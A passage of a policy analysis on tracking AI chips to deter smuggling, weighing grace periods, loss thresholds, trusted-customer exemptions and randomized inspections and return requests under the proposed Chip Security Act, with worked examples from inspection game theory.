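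Suppose 1% of payments are criminal and the bank's checks classify 90% of both criminal and lawful payments correctly. A payment that looks suspicious then has an 8.3% chance of being criminal, and one that looks harmless has a chance of about 0.11%. If the bank reports only suspicious payments, 8.3% of the reported payments will be criminal, compared with 1% if it reports every payment.

The bank will report even a harmless-looking payment if the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds the cost of a report. Suppose a report costs $100 and the government would uncover 10% of unreported laundering. The expected fine is then 0.0011 × 0.1 × the fine, so any fine above about $890,000 makes it cheaper to report everything. These figures are invented, but real fines have been much larger. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for failing to report.

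US data fit the theory. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Excess reports may not have caused the decline, since prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Evidence from Italy is mixed. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concludes that Italian banks probably over-reported between 2009 and 2012. But *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

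A chip-tracking law could create the same incentive if it punished operators for late reports but not for needless ones. Cautious operators would then report every silent chip at once instead of using the grace period to repair it. Their reports would lengthen the queue, and a smuggler's decoys would look like other cautious reports.

Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee would make decoys more expensive, but it could discourage honest operators from reporting. That problem is smaller for pings, because the landmark server records a failure whether or not the operator reports it. Officials could charge only for failures still unexplained after the grace period, though this would still be hard on honest operators with unreliable power.

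### What a flood would cost the smuggler

A chip smuggler can't invent the sources of decoy alerts, as Stick could, because each decoy needs a real, registered accelerator, and the alert identifies its owner. If a company with 5,000 chips caused 500 decoy alerts in a month, a tenth of its chips would be failing checks, which would give investigators a good reason to visit. The alleged Super Micro scheme relied on looking normal rather than on a flood of alerts.

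Decoys that last also take working chips out of use. If a chip earns $2 an hour, keeping 500 of them idle costs about $730,000 a month. Spending that much to hide five chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each makes no sense. The expense would be small beside the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025, but a diversion on that scale would involve thousands of chips. If each one raised its own alert, officials choosing 50 alerts at random would almost certainly pick some of them, even with 500 decoys mixed in.

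Some decoys, such as a false inventory mismatch, are cheaper because they don't stop a chip from working. But investigators can easily clear up a mismatch, because the chip can still prove its identity and answer a ping.

### Shell companies and innocent operators

Grouping alerts by owner fails if the smuggler can spread decoys across many owners. In the earlier example, 500 decoys from one company had almost no effect on the other owners' chance of investigation. If the smuggler split them among 100 shell companies, with five each, there would be 200 owners in the queue. Each owner's monthly chance of investigation would fall from 10% to 5%, and no single company would have an unusual number of alerts.

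Setting this up would take a lot of work, because the shells would need at least 500 real chips between them and each shell would have to pass a seller's checks. The shells would probably share a building, a landlord, a shipping agent or a director, so officials could also group alerts by those links. But many data centers house unrelated customers, so officials could use a shared address to decide which cases to read together without treating every tenant as part of the same scheme.

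A smuggler might instead disrupt a network that innocent operators depend on. The operators' chips would raise the alerts, and grouping alerts by owner would lead officials to the victims. If several owners lost contact at once, the disruption would look like an ordinary mass outage, and officials should treat it as one. The victims would want to find the cause, and the sabotage could leave evidence, so a smuggler would find it hard to keep up such a flood for a year.

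Innocent operators could suffer if officials treated a high number of alerts as a sign of guilt. They might face inspections or delays to their next order, and if officials charged a fee for each unexplained failure, the operators would pay for someone else's sabotage. Officials could avoid some of this harm by waiving the fee when the network company confirms a fault or the same chips respond again from their registered site.

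## How thresholds set to cut noise leave room for diversion

Officials who expect many false alarms will want rules that filter out most of them before an investigator reviews any. A rule might give operators time for repairs, allow a few chips at each site to stop reporting, or close every alert that has a familiar cause. Any rule that treats one kind of alert as harmless also hides diversion that looks the same. How much a smuggler gains depends on how much diversion the rule would miss, whether the smuggler can find that gap, and whether there is an easier way to get the chips.

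### Grace periods

Suppose 95% of harmless failures are short outages that last 12 hours on average, and the other 5% need a spare part and last 14 days on average. If chips in a fleet of 100,000 were silent as often as Delta's, about 650 would be silent at a typical moment, which implies about 553 new failures a day. The table shows how many failures would outlast grace periods of different lengths, assuming repair times within each group are exponentially distributed.

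| Grace period | Failures still open, per 1,000 | Reports per day from 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 553 |
| 1 day | 175 | 97 |
| 3 days | 43 | 24 |
| 7 days | 30 | 17 |
| 30 days | 6 | 3 |

A three-day grace period removes about 96% of the false alarms. Extending it to 30 days removes another 21 reports a day but gives a smuggler 27 more days before BIS hears anything. In the Super Micro case, at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks, so a 30-day grace period would have outlasted the shipments. The repair times used here are invented, but operators' maintenance records could supply real ones. The best grace period is probably near the point where false alarms stop falling quickly.

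A grace period only delays the report of a chip that keeps missing pings, but it becomes a bigger problem if each new explanation restarts the clock. An operator that blamed a power cut, then a switch and then a failed board could get three grace periods for one missing chip. Officials can prevent this by counting from the first missed ping and giving extra time only when a supplier confirms that a part is on order.

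### The reporting clause in the Chip Security Act

Versions of the Chip Security Act differ on whether a reporting requirement is mandatory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, orders the Commerce Secretary to write a final rule "that includes a reporting requirement". Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. A June 17 version kept that requirement, but in Huizenga's June 28 version, the final rule "may include" it.

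If the Secretary left out the reporting requirement, BIS could still check where a chip is and demand the information it needs for its own records. But BIS would have to know which chips to ask about, and the operator or manufacturer could choose not to report failed checks. Congressional negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, so it was unclear whether reporting would be mandatory.

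The bill leaves the number of days that count as reasonable to the final rule, and the Secretary must ask for public comment on the proposed rule first. Operators are likely to ask for longer periods, since they bear the cost of late repairs and unnecessary reports. The clause also mentions evidence of tampering in the same sentence as the repair time, so the Secretary could read it as allowing a delay in reporting tampering too. There is much less reason to wait in that case, because such evidence doesn't clear up by itself as a network fault often does.

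An earlier version, posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), required holders of an export authorization to report "promptly" if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or had been tampered with. A missed ping is probably not credible information that a chip has moved, so an operator could have ignored it and, by not investigating, avoided having anything to report. The 2026 wording closes that gap because failing to confirm the chip's location is enough to require a report.

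The newer wording opens another gap, though. It covers only chips that may have gone to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names. If a chip licensed for Malaysia is in Indonesia when it answers a ping, the mechanism has confirmed that it isn't in China. The move could still violate the license, but this clause would not require anyone to report it. A smuggler could use such a move as the first stage of a longer journey. The Secretary has a separate power to keep a record of each chip's location and user, and could use it to reduce this risk by making operators report any change of country.

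### Tolerated percentages

Officials might also ignore a site until more than 1% of its chips are silent. This rule would be easy to explain and apply, but larger sites need a smaller percentage margin for chance variation. The table assumes that 0.65% of chips are normally silent, as at Delta, and that chips fail independently of one another.

| Chips at the site | Normally silent | Silent chips allowed by the 1% rule | Limit that gives a 5% false-alarm rate |
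|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | About 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 65 | 100 | About 78 |
| 100,000 | 650 | 1,000 | About 692 |

At the smallest site, the 1% rule raises a false alarm in about 11% of checks. At the largest, an operator could remove 350 chips on a typical day without crossing the limit. A limit based on the site's size and normal variation would let the operator remove only about 42. Real outages often take a whole rack offline at once, so officials would need somewhat higher limits than these, but a flat percentage would still let the largest operators remove the most chips undetected.

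The reporting clause covers "any" chip that a mechanism fails to clear, so a percentage tolerance doesn't easily fit it. Officials could still apply one at triage, after operators had reported every failure. This is safer than letting operators withhold reports, because BIS would have the serial numbers and could check whether the same 350 chips failed to respond every day. Chips that never come back online should not be covered by a tolerance meant for brief outages.

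### Lighter checks for trusted customers

Checking every customer equally would waste time on those least likely to smuggle. Huizenga's version of the bill therefore lets the Secretary vary the mechanism by region and company. A US-headquartered company or its subsidiary could qualify by periodically attesting that all its chips were accounted for, provided it certified that it kept secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. Rehman points out that one method can be enough under the bill, so this attestation could be the only check on the company.

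The method affects how often a chip can fail a check. A chip can fail a daily ping 365 times a year but an annual audit only once. An attestation fails only if the company admits it can't account for a chip or someone else discovers the problem. Customers with the lightest checks would therefore have the fewest alerts even if they diverted as many chips as everyone else, and officials could mistake the low count for evidence that these customers deserved their status.

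Other recent rules make similar distinctions. A November 2026 BIS rule added license requirements for five countries but excludes qualifying buyers with US headquarters or a US-headquartered ultimate parent, as long as the exporter reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Martin reports that Nvidia's tracking requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, not to every company that buys its chips.

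Trusted status works only while smugglers stay out of the trusted group. Suppose checks catch 80% of diversions by ordinary customers but only 10% of those by trusted ones. If trusted customers account for 5% of diversions, officials catch about 77% overall. If smugglers learn to buy through trusted companies until half of all diversions go through them, the same checks catch only 45%. Trust based on purchase volume would be especially risky. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 was already Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, before most of the alleged diversion.

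### Closing familiar causes automatically

Software could close any alert that coincides with a confirmed power cut or network fault. This would remove large groups of false alarms, and an outside record of the fault would help show that it caused them. But closing every alert at the affected site would leave room for diversion, because it would also dismiss alerts about chips that the fault could not have stopped from reporting.

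How much cover this gives depends on how often a site has such faults. A site with one four-hour fault a month has cover about 0.5% of the time. A site that loses power for two hours every day has cover more than 8% of the time, and its operator can predict when. The closing rule is therefore much weaker where electricity is unreliable, which is also where officials have the most reason to want it.

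The software could instead pause these alerts and apply the earlier test for lost connections, reopening the alert for any chip that stays silent after its neighbors return. This would keep nearly all the savings, because most chips respond again after a real fault.

### Scoring models trained on past decisions

Officials could instead train a statistical model on earlier alerts and investigate the new alerts it scores as most suspicious. Such a model can combine clues that a simple threshold misses. But its training data record what officials decided about each alert, which isn't always what happened to the chip.

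Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts about chips in storage involve diversion. Officials investigate 50 of the alerts, find one diversion, and close the other 950 as harmless without looking. Their files now show a diversion rate of 0.1%, when the true rate is 2%. A model that treats the uninvestigated alerts as harmless will underestimate the risk by a factor of 20. If officials investigate only alerts with an estimated risk above 1%, they will stop investigating storage alerts. The next year's files will then contain no known diversions from storage, which will seem to confirm the low estimate.

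*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) studies the same problem in policing. It models software that sends officers to the places where police have recorded the most crime. Officers then record more crime there because that is where they are, so the software keeps sending them back regardless of the true crime rates. The paper shows that adjusting for how often police visited each place can correct the loop.

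Chip officials could make a similar correction. In the storage example, the 50 investigated cases give the right rate, one in 50, if officials picked them without regard to how suspicious they looked. If officials picked only the suspicious ones, the rate among the rest would be uncertain. Officials should at least record "closed without investigation" as a separate outcome, since a model can't correct for the difference between investigated and uninvestigated cases if its training data don't record it.

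### From a gap to a smuggler's advantage

These gaps matter only if smugglers can and would use them. The argument that noise-reducing rules help smugglers has four premises:

1. Officials must drop some alerts.
2. Smugglers can learn which ones officials drop.
3. Smugglers can shape a diversion to match.
4. Doing so pays better than getting chips another way.

Officials have to drop alerts about short silences, but not about chips that have been missing for a month. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that BIS can't keep up with diversion unless technology helps companies detect it and the law requires them to report it. But more reports would also mean more cases to judge. In the grace-period example, 100,000 chips produce about 200,000 failures a year, which is too many to investigate. After three days about 8,600 a year remain, still a lot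 for an agency that struggles with its present workload. After 30 days about 1,200 remain, and officials could at least ask for the chip or an outside record in most of those cases.

### Whether smugglers can learn the rule

Much of the rule would be public. The grace period would probably appear in the final regulation, and companies would need to know whether they qualified for lighter checks. Officials could keep triage limits and scoring models secret, but an operator could learn something about them by seeing which of its failures lead to questions.

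*Carnival Booth*, a 2002 paper by Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, describes this weakness in a passenger-screening system that US airports used at the time. The system selected some passengers for extra checks, and passengers could tell when they had been selected. A terrorist group could therefore send its members on harmless flights to find out which of them weren't selected. Keeping the formula secret didn't prevent this, because the group needed to know only who was selected.

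Large chip operators would learn even more easily which failures officials question, since their equipment fails anyway. If officials ask about none of 10 failures of one kind, an operator can be 95% confident only that they question fewer than 26% of such failures. To be equally confident that the rate is under 1%, it needs about 300 failures without a question. At the failure rate in the grace-period example, a company with 10,000 chips would have that many in under six days, while one with 100 chips would need about a year and a half. The larger company wouldn't have to cause any suspicious failures, so officials would see no sign that it was learning.

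This kind of learning works less well for rare events, because few operators will see hundreds of warehouse checks or long absences, and officials may change their rules in the meantime. However, an insider can make this learning unnecessary. The allegedly friendly auditor in the Super Micro case would have known what the audit was going to cover.

### How people behave near known thresholds

Tax records provide some of the clearest evidence that people adjust to a known limit. Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors companies with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Without this monitoring, the number of companies reporting each level of revenue should change smoothly from one level to the next. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) instead found a clear excess of companies just below €6 million, a pattern economists call bunching. The excess was larger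 in industries whose sales leave more of a paper trail, where tax officials could presumably learn more from closer monitoring.

People also split cash payments to stay below reporting limits. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting a transaction to avoid a report is a crime called structuring. Dennis Hastert, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives, withdrew $50,000 at a time until bank staff questioned him in 2012. He then withdrew about $952,000 in amounts of less than $10,000. The smaller withdrawals also attracted investigators, and he pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015.

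Both cases suggest that people can adjust their behavior to fit a rule, but a chip smuggler has less freedom to do so. A company can report €5.9 million in revenue instead of €6.1 million, and a bank customer can choose the size of a transaction. A smuggler who moves servers has to take chips in groups of eight, and the chips stay missing even after the operator explains their absence. Small diversions can fit under a yearly loss limit, but a shipment of thousands of servers can't. Limits based on paperwork, such as declared storage or a company's stated owner, are more like the Spanish revenue figures because the operator can choose what to report.

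Bunching can also help officials, because they can see that too many companies report losses just under the limit without knowing which ones are cheating. If 100 similar sites each had a limit of 56 losses a year and an average of 45, about six sites should report 54, 55 or 56 losses. If 20 did, officials would have a strong reason to look more closely at those sites, although some of them would still be honest.

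Structuring cases show the danger of treating that pattern as proof. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money over suspected structuring. In roughly nine out of ten cases where the source was clear, the money came from lawful sources. A shop owner might deposit $9,000 at a time because an insurance policy covers only $10,000 in cash. A data center might report its losses just before a deadline because its staff work to that deadline.

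### Simpler ways to get chips

The weakest premise, for now, is that smugglers would do better by hiding among false alarms than by using other methods. In the known cases, they mostly got hold of chips before any tracking system would have started checking them.

Some smugglers have resold chips before anyone installed them. In December 2025, the Department of Justice announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misstated what the goods were and where they were going. The smugglers didn't need to explain missed pings, because the chips had no approved data center to answer from. Requiring every chip to answer a first ping by a set date would make this kind of diversion harder, but only after that date.

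Smugglers also commonly divert chips through false end users. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending about 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They had allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company that had never sold real estate. In February 2025, authorities in Singapore charged three men with lying to suppliers about who would use servers. The country's law minister said that case involved about $390 million of equipment, which had gone on to Malaysia. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported Huang's claim at his Senate hearing that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A seller can follow the rules and still have its chips diverted if it believes a customer who lies about the end user.

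Chinese-owned companies can also buy chips inside the United States, where a sale generally isn't an export. In one of the cases announced in December 2025, prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia company owned by a Beijing technology firm, with helping to get chips to China. Prosecutors say others in the scheme bought the chips through straw buyers and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand at US warehouses. Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act does not require chips to be tracked within the United States. A chip smuggled out of the country undeclared might therefore never enter the tracking system, and its failure to report would not trigger an alert.

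A Chinese company that wants computing power can rent accelerators in another country, so it may not need to move any chips. The rented chips will pass every location check because they are where they should be. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The Chip Security Act would ask the Commerce Department to study ways to detect both illegal access and diversion, but its tracking requirement covers only diversion.

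The government has started to restrict this route. BIS (2026) said its November rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits. This rule also has a threshold. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that it is 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 H100s. According to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026), foreign data centers that supply more than this to companies headquartered in China need a license, and those already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to comply.

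This limit could provide the first direct evidence of bunching in chip controls. If the limit applies to each data center separately, a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s at each of ten sites and use 7,500 in total without exceeding it at any site. If officials add up the sites under one owner, the company would have to rent from several owners. Faisal reports that before allocating chips, Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs. With those lists, officials could look for an unusual number of data centers just below the limit, and for one customer renting from many of them.

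The scale of past smuggling also suggests that most of it did not depend on technical excuses. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At Delta's replacement rate, a fleet would need about 31 million chips to have that many permanent failures in a year. But no country required location checks in 2024, so smugglers had no need for such excuses, and the lack of them is weak evidence of what smugglers would do under a tracking system.

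If tracking makes the simpler routes harder, smugglers will have more reason to exploit its thresholds. They may first look for chips the system doesn't track. As drafted, the June bill covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country after the requirement takes effect. Accelerators already abroad would apparently stay exempt until someone moved or sold them, and smugglers would be unlikely to follow the rules when they sold them. Hiding diverted chips among false alarms would become more attractive as those older chips wore out or fell too far behind newer ones in performance.

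### Whether raising costs is enough

A tracking system can be useful even if a determined smuggler could get past it. Suppose a broker expects to make $15,000 on each of 100 diverted chips, or $1.5 million. If officials catch the diversion, the broker loses $3 million worth of chips and pays $4.5 million in penalties. With a probability p of being caught, the expected profit in millions of dollars is

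1.5 × (1 − p) − 7.5 × p

This reaches zero when p is about 17%. Officials could therefore deter the broker while missing most diversions of this kind. A loss limit that catches only 40% of them would be more than enough.

The calculation is less reassuring when buyers are willing to pay more. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by FDD Action, says the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If that gap raised the broker's profit to $30,000 a chip, officials would need to catch about 29% of diversions to remove the incentive. A buyer working for a government might not care about profit, and penalties mean little to someone in a country that won't extradite. Detection also has to lead to punishment. If BIS takes a year to confirm an alert, it may stop the next sale, but the first buyer will already have used the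 chips for a year.

Officials could also do worse without thresholds. Suppose they receive 505 alerts a month, 5 of which are diversions, and have 400 hours to investigate them. If they divide the time evenly, each alert gets about 48 minutes. Assume that the chance of exposing a diversion in t hours is 1 − e^(−t/4), so a short look rarely succeeds but a full day usually does. Officials would then find, on average, about 0.9 of the 5 diversions.

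Now suppose a threshold removes 450 of the 500 false alarms but also hides one diversion. Officials can then spend more than seven hours on each of the remaining 54 alerts, and they find about 3.4 of the 5 diversions. That advantage over chasing every alert shrinks if smugglers adapt. But the threshold would have to hide nearly 80% of diversions before officials did worse than they would by chasing every alert.

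## Random checks and unpredictable thresholds

A smuggler who knows a fixed threshold can stay below it. If officials check only sites with more than ten silent chips, a smuggler can take nine from each of several sites without attracting attention. If officials instead check every site with some probability, a smuggler who learns the rule still can't predict which site they will check next. But the smuggler can respond to the odds, so officials have to choose them carefully.

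### A small inspection game

Game theorists have studied this choice since the 1960s, when they began to analyze arms-control inspections. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces an operator who might gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field and treats such a game as a statistical test in which one side strategically chooses what the data will look like.

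The broker in the previous section gains $1.5 million from a diversion that officials miss and loses $7.5 million if they catch it. Assume that an inspection costs officials $100,000 and always exposes a diversion. Assume also that a diversion harms them by $2 million if they catch it and $7 million if they don't. Each cell of the table gives the officials' result and then the broker's, in millions of dollars.

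| | Broker obeys the law | Broker diverts chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials inspect** | −0.1, 0 | −2.1, −7.5 |
| **Officials don't inspect** | 0, 0 | −7, 1.5 |

The only stable outcome is a mixed strategy, in which officials and the broker both choose at random with the right odds. If officials always inspected, the broker would obey the law and the inspections would waste money. If they then stopped inspecting, the broker would start diverting chips.

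As calculated earlier, the broker breaks even when officials inspect with probability 1/6, or about 17%. If the broker diverts with probability q, officials do equally well by inspecting or not when

−0.1 × (1 − q) − 2.1 × q = −7 × q

which gives a q of 2%. Neither side can then do better by changing its odds, and officials lose $140,000 on average.

Each side's odds depend on the other side's payoffs, so a higher penalty for the broker would reduce inspections but not diversion. If the government doubled the broker's loss to $15 million, officials would inspect only 9% of the time, and the broker would still divert 2% of the time.

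### Announcing the odds in advance

Officials do much better if they can commit to a policy and announce it. If they promise to inspect slightly more than 1/6 of the time, the broker loses money on average by diverting and so obeys the law. The officials' average cost then falls from $140,000 to about $17,000, all of it for inspections. Michael Maschler described this advantage in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves it for a general two-by-two game, in which the inspector uses almost the same odds as before but the operator stops breaking the rule.

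The promise to inspect has to be credible. Once the broker obeys the law, every inspection looks like a waste of money, and an agency as short of staff as BIS would be tempted to skip some. A broker who expected that would start diverting chips again. Congress or the Commerce Department could make the promise more credible by writing a minimum inspection rate into the rule and reserving money for the inspections.

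Outsiders also need a way to check that officials kept to the odds. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel or similar device whose probabilities others can verify. BIS could give an inspector general a sealed random number before each draw and publish it afterward, so that anyone could confirm which sites the number selected.

An announced lottery also partly answers the objection that companies need published, even-handed rules, because operators know the odds and everyone in the same risk group faces the same ones. US law accepts similar reasoning for workplace inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required safety inspectors to get a warrant if an owner refused them entry, but allowed them to get one by showing that they had chosen the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria. That ruling doesn't give BIS a right to enter a building in Malaysia, where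 it needs the operator's consent and probably the government's.

Real inspections can also miss diversions. If replica servers fooled inspectors half the time, officials would have to inspect a third of the time to deter the same broker. Inspections can also raise false alarms, which often harm both sides, as *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) points out. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the operator still obeys the rules when announced inspections can raise false alarms.

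### Why a fixed number of visits leaves a gap

In 1962 Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analyzed a situation in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover. The operator being inspected can count the visits and breaks the rule at most once. After the last visit, the operator can break the rule without being caught.

If a site gets exactly one surprise visit a year and the penalty is five times the gain, as it is for the broker, von Stengel's formulas say how officials should schedule it. They should visit in each of the first three quarters with probability 1/9 and in the last with probability 6/9. The last quarter gets most of the probability because an early visit leaves the rest of the year unguarded. Even so, the broker can wait for the visit and then divert chips. This works if the visit comes in the first three quarters, which has a 1/3 chance, so the plan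 earns the broker $500,000 on average.

Officials could instead give the site a 1/6 chance of a visit every quarter, whatever happened in earlier quarters. The broker then never has a safe quarter and expects to gain nothing from diverting. This policy also needs fewer visits, about 0.67 per site each year instead of one. With 600 sites, officials would make about 100 visits a quarter, usually between 80 and 120. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could similarly set an overall frequency of inspections rather than a fixed number.

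He extends Dresher's game to several violations and proves that the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have gone unnoticed, provided the penalty for each attempt is proportional to its reward. This result is especially useful for chips, because BIS may not know whether an operator has already diverted some.

### Choosing which alerts to investigate

Computer-security researchers have built similar games for choosing among alerts. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, by Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, considers alerts about both outside attackers and malicious insiders. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (2017) models how to allocate alerts for investigation. In *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), an auditor with a limited budget decides which types of alert to check first, and would-be violators respond by choosing another kind of violation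 or giving up.

A hypothetical example shows why the weights matter. In one month, BIS officials receive 300 alerts about chips under repair and 100 about chips in storage, and they can investigate 100 in total. A smuggler gains $1 million from a diversion disguised as a repair and $2 million from one disguised as storage, but loses $5 million if officials investigate the alert. The smuggler knows the policy and picks the better disguise.

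| Policy | Repair alerts investigated | Storage alerts investigated | Smuggler's best expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage alerts first | 0 | 100 | Gains $1 million with a repair story |
| Same chance for every alert | 75 | 25 | Gains $250,000 with a storage story |
| Weighted random draw | 67 | 33 | Loses about $300,000 with either story |

If officials investigate storage alerts first because those diversions are worth more, smugglers who use the repair story face no risk of investigation. Giving every alert an equal chance of investigation is better, but it leaves the storage story profitable. The weighted draw uses the same 100 investigations and makes both stories unprofitable. To set the weights, officials need a rough idea of what each story is worth to smugglers, and a bad estimate could leave one of them profitable.

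Real systems have too many types of alert for anyone to work out the defender's odds by hand. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) train software to find them. They assume a very well-informed attacker who sees the waiting alerts, knows the defender's odds and knows which alerts the defender investigated before, but can't see the next draw. Both sides have limited budgets, and an attack succeeds if the defender investigates none of its alerts in that round.

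The software starts with a few policies for each side and solves the game between them. It then uses a neural network to search for each side's best reply to the other's mix of policies, adds those replies, and solves the larger game. Repeating this produces a randomized policy for the defender that is hard for an attacker to exploit. In tests on network-intrusion and fraud data, Tong and colleagues' policy worked significantly better than the alternatives against this attacker. It also beat them in nearly all cases when some of the assumptions were wrong, such as the defender's estimate of the attacker's budget. *SAC-AP* (2022) applies a newer learning method to much the same game, with an attacker who knows the defender's past policies.

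Chip officials would have an advantage over the defender in these games, because a diverted chip stays missing and they can investigate it in a later round. But Tong and colleagues learn the normal number of false alarms from past logs, reasoning that real attacks are too rare to distort those logs. Diversions may be common enough to distort the first chip-tracking logs, for the reasons given earlier.

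### Drawing the threshold at random

Officials could also vary the threshold that triggers an investigation. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) shows that in industrial plants, setting a fixed threshold to produce fewer false alarms gives an attacker more room to act undetected. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) proposes switching thresholds at random to ease this trade-off.

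Their attacker can rewrite sensor readings and knows how the plant works, the possible thresholds and how often the defender uses each one, but not which one is active. A bigger attack does more harm but goes undetected only if the defender has drawn a loose threshold. If the defender detects the attack, the attacker gains nothing. The defender's loss is the harm from the attack plus a penalty for each false alarm. The researchers solve for the odds of each side's choices at which neither side would gain by changing its own.

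They tested the method on a simulated system of four water tanks with six possible thresholds. On average, the tightest threshold produced a false alarm every 10 time steps and the loosest produced one every million. Against a single type of attacker, the defender used the 100-step threshold a third of the time, the million-step threshold another third, and three thresholds in between for the rest. The table compares this mix with fixed thresholds, using figures calculated from the paper's results.

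| Policy | Average steps between false alarms | Attacker's expected payoff, compared with the loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Always the loosest | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Always the 1,000-step threshold | 1,000 | 50% |
| Always the 100-step threshold | 100 | 33% |
| Random mix | About 285 | 33% |

The mix limits the attacker as much as the fixed 100-step threshold does, with about 65% fewer false alarms. Under the weight the researchers give to a false alarm, the defender's overall loss is also about 19% lower than with the best fixed threshold. These gains depend on the attacker losing everything when caught. A smuggler whose buyer has already received the chips might keep most of the profit even if caught.

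The same idea could apply to the yearly limit on reported chip losses. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip fleet, an operator with 30 genuine failures could divert 26 more chips without exceeding a known limit of 56. Officials could instead choose the limit at random after receiving the yearly reports, using 50 with probability 1/6 and 58 otherwise. The false-alarm rate would stay close to 5%, but the operator could safely divert only 20 chips. Anyone who reported more than 50 losses would face at least a 1/6 chance of investigation, which is enough to make the broker's diversion unprofitable.

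That is a gain of only six chips, because the fixed limit was already fairly tight. Random limits would help more with a looser rule, such as the flat 1% tolerance that lets a large site hide 350 missing chips, although officials could simply tighten that rule instead.

Randomizing the limit also reduces the need for secrecy. Large operators and insiders could learn a secret fixed limit. With a random limit, officials can publish the possible limits and their odds, and keep only the draw secret. If they draw the limit after the reports arrive, there is nothing to leak while operators are deciding what to report.

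Some companies may still object that a loss of 52 chips triggers an investigation one year and not the next. Officials could answer that objection more easily if the random draw led only to a request for evidence, never directly to a penalty.

### Random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald propose return requests, which would check the chips themselves. BIS or an accredited auditor would draw serial numbers at random from a central register, and each chip's owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US government office. BIS would check the chip's identity and send it back. If the chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or didn't arrive, BIS would investigate further or inspect the site.

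The table shows the chance of requesting at least one diverted chip from a fleet of 10,000.

| Requests | If 100 chips are diverted | If 20 chips are diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Just under 40% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 46% |
| 1,400 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Officials could spread the 300 requests over a year, making 25 a month, because chips diverted at the start would still be missing at the end. Random requests are a poor way to find diversions as small as 20 chips, though, and cumulative tests of reported losses would work better.

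The requests would place some burden on honest operators, though Avellar and Grunewald expect them to add only a small fraction to the chip swaps that data centers already make. At the replacement rate they cite, 10,000 chips need about 45 replacements a year, so even 50 requests would more than double the number of swaps, and 300 would multiply it almost eightfold. Their estimate holds only for a much smaller program or a larger pool of chips. The number of requests needed depends mainly on the share of chips diverted, so 300 would also give a 95% chance of catching a 1% diversion among 100,000 chips, which already need about 450 replacements a year. But checking a larger pool this way would make it easy to miss a diversion confined to one small site.

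BIS could reduce the cost by lending owners replacement chips from a reserve, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. The reserve could be small, because 300 requests a year would leave about eight chips away at a time if each were gone for ten days. Without a replacement, each request would cost the owner about $480 in lost income at the earlier figure of $2 an hour, as well as shipping and staff time.

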